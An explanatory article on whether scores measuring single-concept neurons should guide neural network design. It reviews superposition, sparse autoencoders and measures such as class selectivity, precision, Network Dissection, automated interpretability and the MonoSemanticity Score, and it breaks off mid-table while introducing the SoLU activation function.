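# Should measures of single-concept neurons guide the design of neural network architectures?

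## What is a single-concept neuron, and why design a model around it?

Training sets the numbers inside a neural network, so the people who build one do not know in advance what its parts do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The obvious parts to start with are the smallest ones, the neurons. Some neurons, called monosemantic or single-concept neurons, respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. Others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several things with no visible connection. A network full of single-concept neurons should be easier to understand, so some researchers have tried to build such networks, judging each design by a measure of how close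 its neurons come to responding to a single concept.

### Neurons and the privileged basis

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer adds to these vectors, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token's vector separately.

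In its simplest form the MLP block multiplies the incoming vector r by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size:

h = f(W_in r + b), output = W_out h

A neuron is one coordinate of h. A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model that several neuron studies use, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

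The coordinates of h deserve more attention than other directions in the vector because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. If a vector has only matrix multiplications around it, one can rotate it and undo the rotation in the next matrix, which changes the coordinates but not the model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such coordinates a non-privileged basis, and give word embeddings and the residual stream as examples. A nonlinear function removes this freedom. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for these axes. A privileged basis encourages meaningful properties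 to line up with single neurons during training, but does not guarantee it.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the circuit behind subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the parents". A circuit is the small set of connected units that reproduces a behaviour. Their circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the difference.

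### Clean neurons and mixed ones

Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not a single neuron carries it. The term is hard to define more precisely. Counting any function of the input would, as Elhage and colleagues point out, make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude an unknown rule of chemistry that a network had learned. They tentatively define a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. This definition also builds the single-concept neuron into the idea of a feature.

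The best-studied clean neurons are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that each one detects curves at a particular orientation. Images optimised to make the neuron fire show curves, and so do the photographs that activate it most. It also fires for artificial curves, and as an image rotates, it gradually stops firing while the detector for the next orientation takes over. Its incoming weights implement a readable method for detecting curves, and later neurons use its output to detect circles and spirals. When the researchers set the weights by hand to follow that method, the copy behaved much like the original. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, reports that the optimised images still show curves even when the optimisation explicitly rewards variety. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some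 rare second stimulus could still activate the neurons weakly.

The same network contains a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images optimised to activate it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct things, which suggests that it isn't detecting a subtle shape common to all three. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar neuron in a language model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. It responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Single-concept neurons seem to be the exception in large language models.

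Mixed neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

The word "unrelated" is imprecise, which matters for any proposed measure of monosemanticity. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) could not totally rule out a deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, though it found it simpler to suppose that the network had lumped separate features together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger version of this doubt, Nick Cammarata's 2026 proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation across related patterns.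 If he is right, some neurons look mixed only because the observer lacks the concept that unites their inputs.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space (the space whose axes are the neurons).

For example, two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, each of which is either absent or present at full strength. Suppose A activates only the first neuron, giving (1, 0), B activates only the second, giving (0, 1), and C activates both, giving (0.71, 0.71). To check for a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and discards anything below 0.75. When only A is present, the dot products for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.71, so the layer detects only A. When only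 C is present, they are 0.71, 0.71 and 1, so it detects only C. Both neurons are polysemantic, because the first activates for A and C and the second activates for B and C.

Representing a third feature this way causes interference. When A and B occur together, the activations are (1, 1) and the reading for C is 1.41, so C appears to be present when it is not. The harm depends on how often this happens. If A and B each occur independently on one input in a hundred, they coincide on one in ten thousand, and the third feature may be worth an occasional false alarm.

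Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained a small model to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the model stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

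The model trades off two kinds of loss. In a purely linear version, a feature i with importance Iᵢ and direction Wᵢ adds Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² to the loss, which shrinks as the model represents the feature more fully. Two features i and j add Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², which grows as their directions overlap. With only these terms, the model gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU changes this balance by setting negative interference to zero. With a negative bias, it also removes small positive interference, as the 0.75 threshold did in the sketch.

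That model has no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues also trained one with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. As features became rarer, the model had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and by the time each feature was present on about 8% of inputs, no monosemantic neurons were left. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, polysemantic neurons are useful, and removing them could make a model worse.

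Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, while superposition is a hypothesis about how the network represents features, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Having more features than neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that a network might have no more features than neurons and still represent them along rotated directions, so that every neuron responds partly to several features. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights produce them even when neurons outnumber features.

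*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* adds a case in which neurons are mixed because of the computation they perform. A small network can approximate the product of x and y using the squares of x + y and x − y, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Its neurons then fire when either input is large, so they look polysemantic to anyone who expects one neuron for x and another for y, even though the network has only two features and room to represent each separately. The post still holds that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models, and it does not demonstrate the alternatives there. Even so, an architecture that eliminated superposition could have mixed neurons.

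### Taking a trained model apart

The main alternative to designing cleaner neurons is to leave the model unchanged and look for better units after training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a direction in activation space and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly it is present. The units that compute the fᵢ are called latents. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One of these latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which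 the latent is active. No neuron does anything similar. They found only one neuron with any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had a single such example. However, the reconstruction is imperfect, and substituting it for the real activations kept only 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides.

### The case for designing the network instead

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped it might be possible to train networks without polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues made the fullest case for this two years later in *Softmax Linear Units*, which introduced an activation function called SoLU for the purpose. They compare interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled program. An ordinary reverse engineer has to accept the hardware the program runs on, but researchers who study neural networks, or their colleagues, also choose the architecture. Many architectures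 may perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to reverse-engineer. If so, researchers could choose the easier ones and argue for their adoption.

Equal performance is an important condition. Elhage and colleagues remarked that replacing a language model with a linear regression would make it perfectly legible but useless, and they doubted that companies would spend millions of dollars more on training for the sake of interpretability. A fair test therefore compares the modified model with a loss-matched baseline, meaning an ordinary model that predicts equally well.

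Design also has attractions that an SAE lacks. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features, which might one day support the claim that a model has no machinery for, say, deliberate deception. In a network without superposition whose features line up with its neurons, the list of neurons is the list of features. Someone who looks for features after training has to decide how many there are, and ends up with units that aren't themselves parts of the network. Interference between features also pushes towards less superposition during training, whereas an analyst working afterwards has to deal with however much the trained model has.

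### From a score to a design

Choosing architectures this way requires a single-concept score, which is any measure of how cleanly a unit tracks one concept. The procedure is simple enough: train two models that differ only in architecture, score a sample of neurons from each, and prefer the design with the higher score. Whether that is a good idea depends on three links:

1. A higher score means that the model has more single-concept neurons.
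2. This remains true once designers are choosing architectures to raise the score.
3. Having more single-concept neurons makes the model easier to understand or to use.

A score may rate a neuron as single-concept when it responds to several concepts. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues often saw a neuron with one primary feature, attached by a large weight, and several secondary features, attached by small ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from the primary feature, so it seems to respond to a single concept in its top-activating examples, but much less so over its full activation range. Neurons in trained language models may be mixed in a similar way. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sort a neuron's activations into clusters by meaning before describing it, and report finding previously hidden polysemanticity.

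Optimising for a score can break its correlation with the property it is meant to measure, which is known as the Goodhart effect. In ordinary models, neurons whose top examples all show one concept might well tend to respond only to that concept at weaker activations too. But a designer who selects for single-concept top examples will favour any architecture that produces them, including one that merely moves the other features into weaker activations. The correlation in ordinary models is weak evidence of how often that happens.

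Recent work suggests that neurons can help us understand a model even when they are not individually clean. Arora and colleagues found that, with a better method for picking out the important units, circuits made of ordinary neurons are about as small as circuits made of SAE latents, and around 200 neurons reproduced subject–verb agreement almost perfectly. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that act together across many prompts. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing the six changes the model's predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 4.99. Silencing all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four general-purpose neurons (ones that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts)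 barely changes the predictions (0.053). Such groups are far from a full account of the model, since they explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of held-out prompts. But the search found them in a model that nobody had designed to be legible, and it selected neurons for their joint effect on predictions, without testing whether each one tracked a single concept. An architecture with cleaner neurons would have to make this kind of work easier than it is in an ordinary model, and counting clean neurons cannot show whether it does.

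## How is it measured whether a neuron tracks one concept?

If a neuron tracks one concept, the inputs that activate it should all show that concept, and inputs that show the concept should activate it. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) measures these conditions separately, because a neuron can meet either one without the other. For example, a neuron that fires only for three photographs of koalas meets the first condition but misses nearly all koalas. Most scores focus on whether the activating inputs belong together. They differ mainly in which activations they include and how they determine whether two inputs show the same concept.

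A hypothetical neuron shows how much these choices matter. It is tested on 2,000 text snippets, of which 100 are about chess, 450 about baking, 450 about shipping, 500 about gardening and 500 about tax. Its activation is 10 on every chess snippet, 2 on every baking or shipping snippet, and 0 on the rest. Chess snippets activate it five times as strongly as baking or shipping snippets do, but baking and shipping make up 90% of the snippets that activate it.

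### Labelled classes

The class selectivity index compares a neuron's average response to its preferred class with its average response to the other classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, define it for image classifiers as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest mean activation for any class and μ_rest is the mean for the remaining classes. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator, which prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires.) The means cover the whole test set, so weak activations count as well as strong ones. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. It requires a class label for every input, but no second model.

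For the chess neuron, μ_max is 10 and μ_rest is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, so the index is 9/11, or 0.82. The index depends partly on how many topics in the dataset don't activate the neuron. Without gardening and tax, μ_rest would be 2 and the index would fall to 0.67. With another 95 topics that don't activate the neuron, the index would rise to 0.99. A neuron that responded equally to two classes out of a thousand, and to nothing else, would score 0.998. A high index on a dataset with many classes is therefore weak evidence that a neuron tracks only one concept.

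Even a perfect index shows only that no other labelled class activates the neuron. The neuron might still respond to only a few images from its class, or to a background those images share. Another limitation, which Leavitt and Morcos mention, is that a neuron carrying some information about many classes gets a low index. The index is differentiable, so a designer can add it to the training objective and raise it directly.

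A simpler measure is precision, the share of a neuron's top-activating examples that belong to one class. The 20 snippets that activate the chess neuron most strongly are all about chess, so its precision is 100%, the same as for a neuron that fired only for chess. Human raters make much the same check when they read a neuron's strongest examples, as Elhage and colleagues' raters did for SoLU. But of the 1,000 snippets that activate the chess neuron at all, only 100, or 10%, are about chess.

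So the same neuron is fairly selective (0.82), perfectly clean (100%) or mostly about something else (10%), depending on the measure. Each measure has a reasonable use. When the neuron fires at 10, "chess" is a reliable guess at what the text is about, but it is a poor description of what the neuron contributes to the next layer, because over the whole dataset the chess snippets add up to 1,000 units of activation, and baking and shipping add up to 1,800.

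Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found this kind of disagreement in a real network, the early image classifier AlexNet. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, they applied several measures to the same units, using 721,536 images that AlexNet had classified correctly. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated unit 1199 in layer fc6, 59 showed monarch butterflies, which is a precision of 0.98. The unit also scored 0.92 on an index almost identical to SI. Zhou and colleagues had earlier called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75, so by their standard this was a monarch detector. But the top 60 images included only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 monarchs, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all.

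Gale and colleagues also looked for the activation threshold that best separates one class from the rest. They scored each threshold by its informedness, which is the share of the class above the threshold minus the share of all other images above it. Unit 1199 reached 0.82, but more than 99% of the images above its best threshold showed something other than a monarch. Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images, so even a fairly selective unit would fire mostly for other images. A unit that fired for every monarch and just 5% of the other images would be wrong about 97% of the time when it fired.

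The measures disagreed across whole layers too. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 sampled units scored above 0.9 on the selectivity index, while only 14 had a precision above 0.9. With a thousand classes, this is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic above. The strictest measure was the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class, and the highest share for any unit in the sample was 8%.

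### Labelled regions of an image

A class label applies to a whole image, so it can't reveal which part of the image activates a unit. *Network Dissection* (2017) uses finer labels from a dataset called Broden, in which people have marked the pixels that show particular colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The method applies to convolutional units, which produce a map of activations with one value for each location in the image. It has four steps:

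1. Record the unit's activation map for every image in Broden.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Compare this region with the pixels labelled as a given concept, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area in both regions divided by the area in either, totalled over the dataset.

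A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU for that concept is high enough. The usual cut-off is 0.04, which *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two regions of equal size reach this cut-off when they share about 8% of their area. Even so, the paper notes that only a small fraction of units reached it in the network that *Network Dissection* had rated most interpretable.

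Some of these low values follow from the method. Because the threshold always keeps the top 0.5% of locations, a unit can score 1 only if its concept also covers 0.5% of the area. If a unit responds perfectly to something that covers 5% of the area, such as sky, the region above the threshold covers at most a tenth of the sky, and its IoU cannot exceed 0.1. The score therefore reflects how much area a concept covers as well as how cleanly the unit tracks it.

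A perfect IoU would show that the unit's strongest activations coincide exactly with one labelled concept, but not what the unit does at the other 99.5% of locations or whether the network uses the unit to recognise the concept. A low IoU is also ambiguous. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden, however clear that concept is to people. Gale and colleagues tested the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks on ordinary photographs. None reached a precision of 0.75, and for one unit, none of the 60 images that activated it most strongly contained a bus.

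### Written descriptions

Language has far more concepts than anyone could list and label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore replaced the list with written descriptions, an approach known as automated interpretability, or AutoInterp. They showed GPT-4 some passages along with a neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what activates the neuron. GPT-4 then received only the description and new text, and predicted the activation on each token. This second step is called simulation. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

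ρ = cov(s, a) / (σ_s σ_a)

OpenAI, where the work took place, released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. It also reported that models trained with different activation functions got higher scores, so researchers can use AutoInterp to choose between architectures.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, which affects the choice of inputs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that researchers usually mix a unit's strongest examples with random text. The strongest examples keep the estimate stable when there are few passages, but they bias it towards the top of the unit's activation range.

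Sampling the full range only partly solves this problem. Suppose the description of the invented neuron is "chess", and the simulator predicts 10 for every chess snippet and 0 for everything else. The correlation over all 2,000 snippets is 0.90, although the description misses 900 of the 1,000 snippets that activate the neuron. A small number of large activations account for most of the variance, so predictions that get those right will correlate well with the neuron's actual activations.

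Paulo and colleagues propose detection as an alternative that takes less compute. The judge, again a language model, reads the description and several passages and decides which passages activate the unit. Since each answer is only yes or no, weak activations can count as much as strong ones. Suppose half the test passages don't activate the chess neuron and the other half come from its full range of activations. A judge using the description "chess" correctly rejects all of the first half but identifies only 10% of the second. Its accuracy is 55%, where guessing would give 50%. If the activating passages all come from the top of the range, its accuracy is 100%. A related test, fuzzing, marks particular tokens in each passage and asks the judge whether those are the ones that activate the unit. This helps catch cases where the judge picked the right passage for the wrong reason.

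A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind the detection method, gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every activation, but also a lot of text that doesn't activate the unit. "Stop after don't" only describes text that does, but misses the cases with "won't". EleutherAI considers simulation biased in favour of coverage, which helps descriptions that are too broad.

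The description also depends on which examples are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on top-activating examples are concise and specific but often fail to fit weaker activations, while descriptions based on a wider sample can become too broad to mean much. The description of one of their SAE latents began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", but it still scored 0.68 for detection.

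A perfect AutoInterp score would show that someone can predict when a unit fires from a written description, but not that the description names a single concept. The description "chess, baking or shipping" would give the invented neuron a detection score of 100%, even though it lists three concepts. A polysemantic neuron can therefore score well if its meanings fit in a short list.

Low scores can mislead too, because the describer may have missed the pattern or the pattern may lie in the unit's effects. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and it scored only 0.6 for detection. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests separately whether a neuron fires on all and only the inputs its description picks out, and whether it has the causal role in the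 model that the description implies. According to Paulo and colleagues, this work showed that AutoInterp scores are a poor guide to whether a description predicts the effect of intervening on a neuron.

### Similarity between inputs

Another approach measures how similar the inputs that activate a unit are to one another, without naming the concept. An encoder, usually a separate pretrained network, turns each input into a vector called an embedding. The similarity of two inputs is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Clarity, a measure from Dreyer and colleagues' work on the tool SemanticLens, is the average similarity between a unit's top-activating examples. Bağcı and colleagues use a score of this type but take the embeddings from the model under study.

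Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, extended the idea to the full activation range with their MonoSemanticity Score. They saw no good way to fix the number of top images, since some units are much more specialised than others. Instead, they use every image in a large, varied set and weight it by how strongly it activates the unit. They first rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If ãₙ is the rescaled activation for image n, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, then

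MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. But the text describes a weighted average and reports scores as high as 1.00, which dividing by the number of pairs could not produce.)

To score the chess neuron, suppose snippets on the same topic have a similarity of 1 and snippets on different topics 0. The 20 snippets that activate it most strongly are all about chess, so its Clarity is 1.00. Its MonoSemanticity Score is 0.33, about what a neuron would score if it fired equally for three equally common topics. The weighting works as its designers intended here, because 900 weak activations together have more influence than 100 strong ones.

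Pach and colleagues checked their score against human judgement. They showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, slightly better than chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This supports the score as a measure of how similar the strongest images look. The participants never saw images that activated the units more weakly, so the study did not test what the score adds to Clarity.

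The encoder also affects the result. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports the average similarity between images under three encoders. It was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP, whose embeddings all point in broadly similar directions. A unit that fired equally for every image would therefore score about 0.07 with DINOv3 and 0.52 with CLIP. When Filus and Pokuciński scored SAE latents with each encoder, CLIP consistently gave the highest values and DINOv3 the lowest. A MonoSemanticity Score therefore means little without knowing which encoder was used and what a random unit would score with it.

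The score is also difficult to use for comparing SAE latents with ordinary units. Pach and colleagues report that the best ordinary unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00. But most of these ordinary units were coordinates of the residual stream, which are not neurons in the strict sense. They take both negative and positive values, so after rescaling, a typical image probably lands near the middle and receives substantial weight. The unit's score then approaches the average similarity of the whole dataset, whatever the unit responds to most strongly. SAE latents are zero on most images, which removes those images from the calculation.

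A perfect score would show that the encoder places all of a unit's activating images in the same direction. The unit might track a single concept, or it might only fire for a few nearly identical photographs. People also might not recognise what the images have in common. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) adapts the score to shopping recommendations by taking similarities from the recommender's own product embeddings. This removes the need for an outside encoder, but a high score then means only that a latent groups products the recommender already treats as similar.

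### Shared latents

Filus and Pokuciński's own proposal, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, uses neither labels nor an encoder. It compares inputs by which SAE latents they activate. A latent counts as active on an image if it exceeds its average activation on the training data. Let Bₙ be the set of latents active on image n. The similarity of images n and m is

T(n, m) = |Bₙ ∩ Bₘ| / ( |Bₙ ∩ Bₘ| + α|Bₙ \ Bₘ| + β|Bₘ \ Bₙ| )

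The numerator counts the latents that the two images share. The other two terms in the denominator count the latents active on only one image. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which turns the formula into the Jaccard index, the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either image. A latent's score averages T over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it. Every activation above the threshold counts equally, so the score covers most of the activation range but ignores differences in strength.

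The reasoning is that a latent for bird wings will usually fire along with latents for beaks and feathers, whereas a polysemantic latent will fire in several unrelated contexts. The measure works less well for concepts that occur in many contexts. A latent could track the colour red perfectly and still score low, because red cars, red dresses and strawberries have little else in common. A latent would score 1 only if all the images it fired on activated exactly the same set of latents, which is a stricter requirement than tracking one concept. The score also depends on the quality of the other latents.

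In tests on SAEs trained on DINOv3, the Tversky and MonoSemanticity Scores usually agreed, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations, but they could differ on particular latents. One latent, which fired for islands and musical instruments, had a Tversky score of 0.12. Another, which fired for a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food, had a Tversky score of 0.05. The MonoSemanticity Score was about 0.3 for both, and slightly higher for the more mixed latent. DINOv3 had the lowest average similarity of the encoders, so generally inflated similarities are unlikely to explain this case.

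The scores use the following inputs and give the following results for the chess neuron, taking "chess" as its description where one is needed:

| Score | Activations used | Concept labels | Outside encoder or judge | Chess neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | Full range, averaged by class | Yes | None | 0.82 |
| Precision | Top 20 | Yes | None | 1.00 |
| Network Dissection | Top 0.5% of image locations | Yes, for pixels | None | Images only |
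| Simulation | Usually top and random | No | Language model | 0.90 (full range) |
| Detection | Any part of the range, plus silent inputs | No | Language model | 0.55 (full range) |
| Clarity | Top examples | No | Encoder | 1.00 |
| MonoSemanticity Score | Full range, weighted by strength | No | Encoder | 0.33 |
| Tversky score | All above the latent's average | No | None | Depends on other units |

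Measures also conflict in real comparisons. When Bağcı and colleagues tested methods for separating mixed units, a panel of AI judges ranked one method first, but it came fifth by the similarity of top examples.

### Words with two meanings

All of these scores depend on deciding when two inputs show different concepts, which is harder than it looks for language. If a neuron fires for both "river bank" and "savings bank", a measure based on meaning will count it as polysemantic. But the neuron might simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how much this affects measures of neuron overlap, meaning how similar the activations of an MLP layer are for two inputs. They used 407 ambiguous words from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the intended meaning of each word, and compared pairs of sentences under four conditions:

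| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | SL: "bank" and "bank", both financial | PS: "bank" (financial) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | SYN: a word and its synonym | CL: two unrelated words |

In all nine models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, one word used in two senses produced more overlap than synonyms did. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, the average overlap was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Synonyms would have produced more overlap if neurons mainly tracked meaning.

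They summarise the effect with a ratio:

R_lex = (PS − SYN) / (SL − CL)

R_lex is easier to interpret if we assume that a shared word adds w to the overlap and a shared meaning adds m. Then PS − SYN is w − m, and SL − CL is w + m, so R_lex = (w − m)/(w + m). A value of 0 means word and meaning matter equally, and 1 means only the word matters. LLaMA-2-70B's value of 0.45 implies that the shared word accounts for almost three quarters of the extra overlap. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, as one would expect if the model gradually determines which meaning is intended.

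Much of the effect may come directly from the input. Ait Hou and Hwa computed the same ratio for the token embeddings, before the model has done any processing, and argued that a higher value in the MLP layers would show that the effect is not simply inherited. The embeddings gave 0.71 to 0.88, and most of GPT-2's layers must fall below that. The criticism of the overlap measures still holds, because overlap inherited from the input is not evidence that a neuron combines unrelated concepts.

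The effect on individual neurons is smaller. Ait Hou and Hwa identified neurons that respond reliably to one word and subtracted the expected effect of word form from those neurons' polysemanticity scores. In GPT-2, this removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5% of flagged neurons in one layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider these figures conservative because they corrected only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word. The correction needs text labelled with word meanings, which limits its use on ordinary data.

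SAE latents had the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on ambiguous words responded about equally to both meanings, and an SAE with four times as many latents did no better. One example, latent 5132 in a GPT-2 SAE, is less convincing. It fires about equally for both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. But it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly be tracking any particular word. The example is better evidence against the latent's automatic description, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", which cannot be right for a latent that fires on nearly half of all inputs.

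### Several concepts at different strengths

Counting the concepts that activate a neuron also discards how strongly each one activates it. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) began with such a count in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured what share of these units appeared on every list. With four parts of speech as the concepts, the share was about 38% for the coordinates of a layer in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and about 18% for an SAE with 16,000 latents.

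Plots of the activations, however, showed that some shared units had the same distribution of activations for every concept. Others responded to several concepts at clearly separate levels, so the activation alone was enough to tell the concepts apart. The overlap count rates both kinds of unit as equally polysemantic.

Their alternative measures how far apart the distributions are. For k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activations on concept i, and let M be the average of these distributions. With H standing for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the separability of the unit is

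D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

The quantity in square brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A layer's score is the average over its units. On a dataset of news stories with four topics, the score rose from 0.366 for Gemma's own coordinates to 0.650 for the 16,000-latent SAE and 0.709 for one with 65,000 latents. The method uses the full activation range and needs labelled concepts, but no outside encoder.

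The chess neuron gets 0.81 on this measure because its activation distinguishes chess from baking and shipping, and all three from gardening and tax. Suppose another neuron's activation is always 10 for chess, 8 for baking, 6 for shipping, 4 for gardening and 2 for tax. It responds to every topic in the dataset, and its separability is a perfect 1.00. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a neuron with distinct levels may still count as monosemantic, since its activation reveals which concept is present.

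That is a different property from responding to one coherent concept, and the rest of the network may not be able to use it. A neuron in a later layer receives the activation multiplied by a single weight. With a suitable threshold, it could respond to chess alone. To respond to shipping alone, it would have to fire at 6 but stay inactive at 4 and 8, which a single ReLU neuron cannot do from this input. A chess snippet would also be indistinguishable from a mixture of topics whose contributions added up to 10.

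## What happened when such a score was used to choose an activation function?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a single-concept score to judge SoLU (softmax linear unit), an activation function they had designed for interpretability. The score was a form of precision, based on human ratings of each neuron's top-activating examples. At most of the sizes tested, SoLU models scored far better than ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The researchers later concluded that the score was probably a poor way to choose between architectures.

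### How SoLU favours concentrated activations

Many transformers use the activation function GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so GeLU behaves much like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

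Here x is the vector of inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and * multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The softmax gives each neuron a positive share, with the shares adding up to 1. A neuron whose input is much larger than the others' gets a share close to 1, so its value hardly changes. When neurons have similar inputs, they split the share and all their values shrink.

The formulas give these results for a layer of four neurons:

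| Input | After GeLU | After SoLU |
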